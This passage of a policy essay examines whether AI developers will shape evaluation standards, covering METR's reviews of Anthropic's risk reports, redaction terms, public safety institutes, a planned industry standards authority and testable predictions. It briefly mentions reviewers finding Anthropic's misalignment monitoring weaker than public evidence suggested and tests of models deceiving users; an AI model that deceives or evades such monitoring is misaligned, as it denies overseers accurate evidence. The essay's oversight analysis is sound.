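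The claim that attendance and drafting shape the text is better supported for drafting than for attendance. No study of Codex or ISO has shown that giving industry a larger share of the seats produces a text more favorable to it, and in the formula negotiations industry's success varied while its share stayed about the same. The evidence is better for control of the test method. Manufacturers did much of the technical work on the tests for cigarettes and televisions, and both tests made the products look better than they were in use. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best counterexample, because a Microsoft employee edited it and the European Commission still found it unsuitable for the AI Act. A more accurate premise would be that whoever supplies the method and the data tends to shape the text, unless someone who can reject the text checks the work.

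SC 42 and JTC 21 have similar rules, including votes by national bodies. But the argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) found that standards bodies had concentrated on common terms and on AI in general. Much of the work on testing frontier models happens in government institutes, small non-profits and the companies themselves, where national bodies don't vote. The record of ISO and Codex is a poorer guide to these places, which could turn out better or worse than the committees.

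The AI companies' lead in money is hard to dispute. Their lead in knowledge has a precedent in pesticides, where manufacturers also supplied almost all the data on their products. But outsiders can check pesticides more easily than AI models. A laboratory can buy a weedkiller or a packet of cigarettes and repeat the manufacturer's test without permission. It can also put questions to a released AI model, but it generally needs the developer's help to study an unreleased model, switch off a model's safeguards or see its training records. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it freely. The best objection to this premise is that several governments now employ people who can run such tests, while many food delegations had no such help.

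### An evaluator that depends on the developer

A review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, illustrates what outside reviewers can and cannot do. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote a report on the risks its models pose, with a fuller version for internal use. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the part about models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, using only the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and its feedback led to only minor changes.

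The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They also saw examples, left out of the public version, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Like the scientists who advise Codex on pesticides, METR reached its own conclusions, but the company under review had chosen and written up the evidence. METR's criticism shows that an evaluator can depend on a developer's information and still disagree with the developer.

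METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would see roughly what employees see. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, says the team has six researchers. He quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and that METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified.

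The first results show how much the terms matter. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR now knows much more than it did in October, but readers must take more of its reasoning on trust.

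Outside reviewers may also affect what a developer writes. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of an earlier Anthropic report, and it expected the company to revise the public version as the updated review described. All of this still depends on agreements that Anthropic chose to make. An evaluation standard could make such terms mandatory for every developer, so companies may well seek changes to the clause on access.

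### Fast technology and slow committees

Under ISO's new rules, a project can take up to 36 months to reach approval. Fort notes that committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner. A test method chosen at the start of a project could therefore be eight years old when the first routine revision begins. Today, an eight-year-old method would date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

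An AI benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, can also become "saturated", meaning that the best models all score too highly for it to distinguish between them. If a committee wrote a particular benchmark and pass mark into a standard, both might be useless by the time the standard was published. The committee therefore has a legitimate reason to describe a process, such as choosing suitable tests and recording the results, without setting a pass mark.

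This weakens one inference from the ISO record. ISO 14001 sets no level of environmental performance, and critics suspect that companies wanted to avoid one. The lack of performance levels in an AI standard would be weaker evidence of company influence, because a committee with no company members might also leave them out. Companies would still benefit. If a standard requires only "suitable" tests, the developer decides which tests are suitable, and its current practice becomes the working standard by default.

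Committees may also have little to copy besides what AI companies already do. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. If the newest safeguards exist only inside the companies, even an independent drafter will have to start from them.

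### Rival companies and rival states

Only a few companies build frontier models, and a small group with a lot at stake can organise easily. But these companies also compete, so each has a reason to expose a test that makes a competitor's model look better than it is. Rivalry among cigarette makers did not protect smokers, because the companies that quarrelled over Barclay eventually settled the dispute among themselves.

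Competition also gives companies a reason for secrecy. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate worry, but redaction also keeps rivals from checking one another's evidence. A trusted outsider can partly solve this problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a single assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of them redacted anything important to its conclusions.

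Governments with different interests could also check each other. The EU resisted Codex limits on growth promoters for years because it had scientists, votes and a large market. It might also resist a weak AI test proposed by American companies. But governments often defend their own companies. According to its parent agency, NIST (2026), the American AI standards centre CAISI worked on evaluation methods "in close concert with industry" and will continue to advocate for US interests in international talks.

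Disagreement between states may produce more standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and reports that companies are unsure which ones to follow. When several standards cover the same subject, a company can also pick the least demanding. Google's charitable arm paid for the study and two Microsoft employees were among its advisers, though its authors declare no conflicts of interest.

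Fort compares three groupings of countries for writing safety standards. A committee as broad as SC 42 would have high legitimacy but respond slowly and have less expertise. A group of like-minded rich countries would be fast and expert but have little legitimacy elsewhere. A group that added China to the American side would fall in between. Fort thinks safety thresholds suit the like-minded group best, because its members are more likely to agree on how much risk to accept. The countries left out would then adopt a limit others chose, as many already do with Codex standards.

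### What public institutes add

Governments' expertise is the clearest difference from the food and ISO record. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and other governments followed. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists £100 million for the British institute until 2030, C$50 million for the Canadian one and $10 million for the American one for 2024 and 2025. The British money averages about £14 million a year over seven years, which is roughly what the first Codex Trust Fund received in total over 12 years.

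The money pays for the ability to judge tests, and sometimes to design them. Britain, Singapore and Japan led a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), an account by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. In the 1980s, the cigarette industry's research association did much of the scientific work on cigarettes for ISO, and there was no similar exercise.

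The first AI safety institutes had no regulatory powers. They can tell a committee that a test is poor, but they cannot make a company hand over a model. Araujo and colleagues also report a concern that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. The British institute says it does not seek to mandate requirements and will work with developers and others on practices that could later inform formal standards. Companies will therefore help write the guidance that a committee may later start from.

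The institutes also come mostly from high-income economies. Their international network consists of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Kenya is the only member that is not high-income. China, India and Brazil are absent, although all three could build their own expertise. A poor country that could not afford to send an engineer to ISO is unlikely to have an AI institute, so public expertise may help governments catch up with companies but leave poorer governments further behind richer ones.

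### Where evaluation methods are being set in 2026

Four kinds of organisation are now working on how to test AI, and they differ greatly in who may enter and who pays.

| Place | Who can take part | Who decides | Public funding | Work on evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Experts appointed by national bodies and liaison organisations | National bodies, with equal votes | Some national bodies are public; companies pay their own experts | Drafts on red teaming and on judging written output |
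| Institutes' network | Public institutes; companies and civil society join some meetings | The institutes | Yes | A guide to automated tests |
| EU code of practice | Nearly a thousand people and organisations contributed | Independent experts wrote it for the EU's AI Office | Yes | Rules on the quality of evaluations |
| Planned industry authority | Not yet known | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing it | None announced | None yet |

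The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) after a meeting in San Diego, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its first guide, *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), came out in July and builds on a draft that NIST had released for public comment.

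The guide tells evaluators to start by deciding what question the test should answer, defining the ability to be measured, and checking that the chosen benchmark measures it. They then set the wording of the prompts, the scoring rules and the number of attempts. Next, they try to draw out the model's best performance, a step known as capability elicitation, and record every change along the way. If another AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its marks.

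Choices like these can change a result more than the model does. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The reported figure would be 20% under a standard that counts one attempt and 89% under one that allows ten. A criminal can usually try ten times, so the higher figure better measures the risk of misuse. In a draft standard, the number of attempts would look like a minor technical setting, much as the size of a smoking machine's puff did.

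The guide does not cover red teaming, how to interpret results, or tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user), and it gives no detailed guidance on agents. These subjects matter a great deal for safety, but there is no sign that companies asked for the omissions. The guide concentrates on the kind of test that new evaluators are likely to run first, and the science is unsettled. According to the AI Security Institute, members at the San Diego meeting in December 2025 agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but did not agree on how. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give particular attention to agents next.

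The EU code places stronger requirements on the companies that sign it. According to the network's guide, the code requires evaluations of general-purpose models to have internal validity (the result comes from the ability under test and not from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the laboratory) and reproducibility (someone else can obtain the same result). These requirements apply to the evaluation and do not limit what a model may be able to do, but they give the AI Office grounds to reject a poor test. The institutes' network cannot reject one.

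The planned industry authority would be the most favourable arrangement for companies. OpenAI confirmed the project in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

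The companies based their plan for the authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without a similar agency overseeing the authority, the companies could write the tests, supply the evidence and decide who may audit them, and nobody outside could refuse the text. The authority would probably work faster than ISO, and its founders know frontier models better than anyone. Its independence will depend on details the companies have not announced, such as who sits on its board and whether it publishes its drafts.

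Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, see a "democratic deficit" in relying on industry for technical standards, although Clark works for Anthropic. They propose that governments set required outcomes, license private regulators, and audit those regulators against the outcomes. Companies would have to hire one of the licensed regulators. This would restore an outside power to refuse, but the regulators would earn their income from the companies they regulate, so a lenient one could attract more clients until government auditors caught it.

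Government control does not guarantee openness either. On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Even ISO lets the public comment on its drafts through national bodies.

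### Predictions that could fail

If the argument from precedent is sound, it should help us predict something about standards that nobody has written yet. These predictions run to the end of 2028, because the industry authority should have published its first standards by then if it launches on schedule.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Formal standards will prescribe steps and reports for testing AI, but no level of dangerous ability at which a company must hold back a model | A standard sets such a level, and at least one leading model fails it |
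| The industry authority will take most of its required tests from its founders' existing practice | Most of the tests come from public institutes, universities or independent evaluators |
| Standards will call for outside evaluation but let the developer decide what evaluators may see and publish | A standard lists the evidence that evaluators must receive and allows only narrow redactions |
| The founders will meet the authority's first standards without changing much | One of them has to delay a release or add a safeguard in order to comply |
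| Public bodies will produce more demanding tests than the industry authority | The authority's tests find at least as many problems in the same models |

The prediction about process requirements is the most likely to come true but the least informative, because fast-changing technology and engineers' reluctance to decide how much risk is acceptable would lead to the same result. Public institutes also favour process and disclosure. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, advises evaluators on what to report but not on which results are good enough. A missing threshold would be evidence of company influence only if the comments showed that companies had asked a committee to remove one that other members supported.

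The prediction about test methods already looks doubtful outside the industry authority. The network's guide relies mainly on NIST, and it refers readers to METR, the research organisation RAND and academic researchers for subjects it doesn't cover. The British institute also publishes Inspect, a software tool that comes with many public benchmarks. To test the prediction for the authority, someone would have to save the founders' current testing documents before drafting begins. Otherwise, no one could tell later whether the standard had copied the companies or the companies had adapted to the standard. Even if the standard had copied them, that would not show that the tests were bad.

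Evaluators' access is a better test of the argument, because the speed of the technology does not explain why an evaluator should see less. Protecting trade secrets is part of the reason, but Anthropic accepted limits on its right to redact in its agreement with METR. A standard that let developers redact whatever they liked would be weaker than terms a leading developer has already accepted. Lack of expertise would be a poor explanation for that, and the next step would be to find out who had asked for the wording.

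The research on Codex lacks a similar case with less industry involvement, and the comparison between public and industry tests comes closest to providing one. Two groups, one led by governments and the other by companies, may soon write tests for the same models in the same years. An independent laboratory could run both sets on the same models and count the serious problems each finds. If the companies' tests found as many as the public tests, the argument from precedent would be much weaker. If they missed problems that the public tests caught, the drafts and comments might show whether the founders had known about the gaps.
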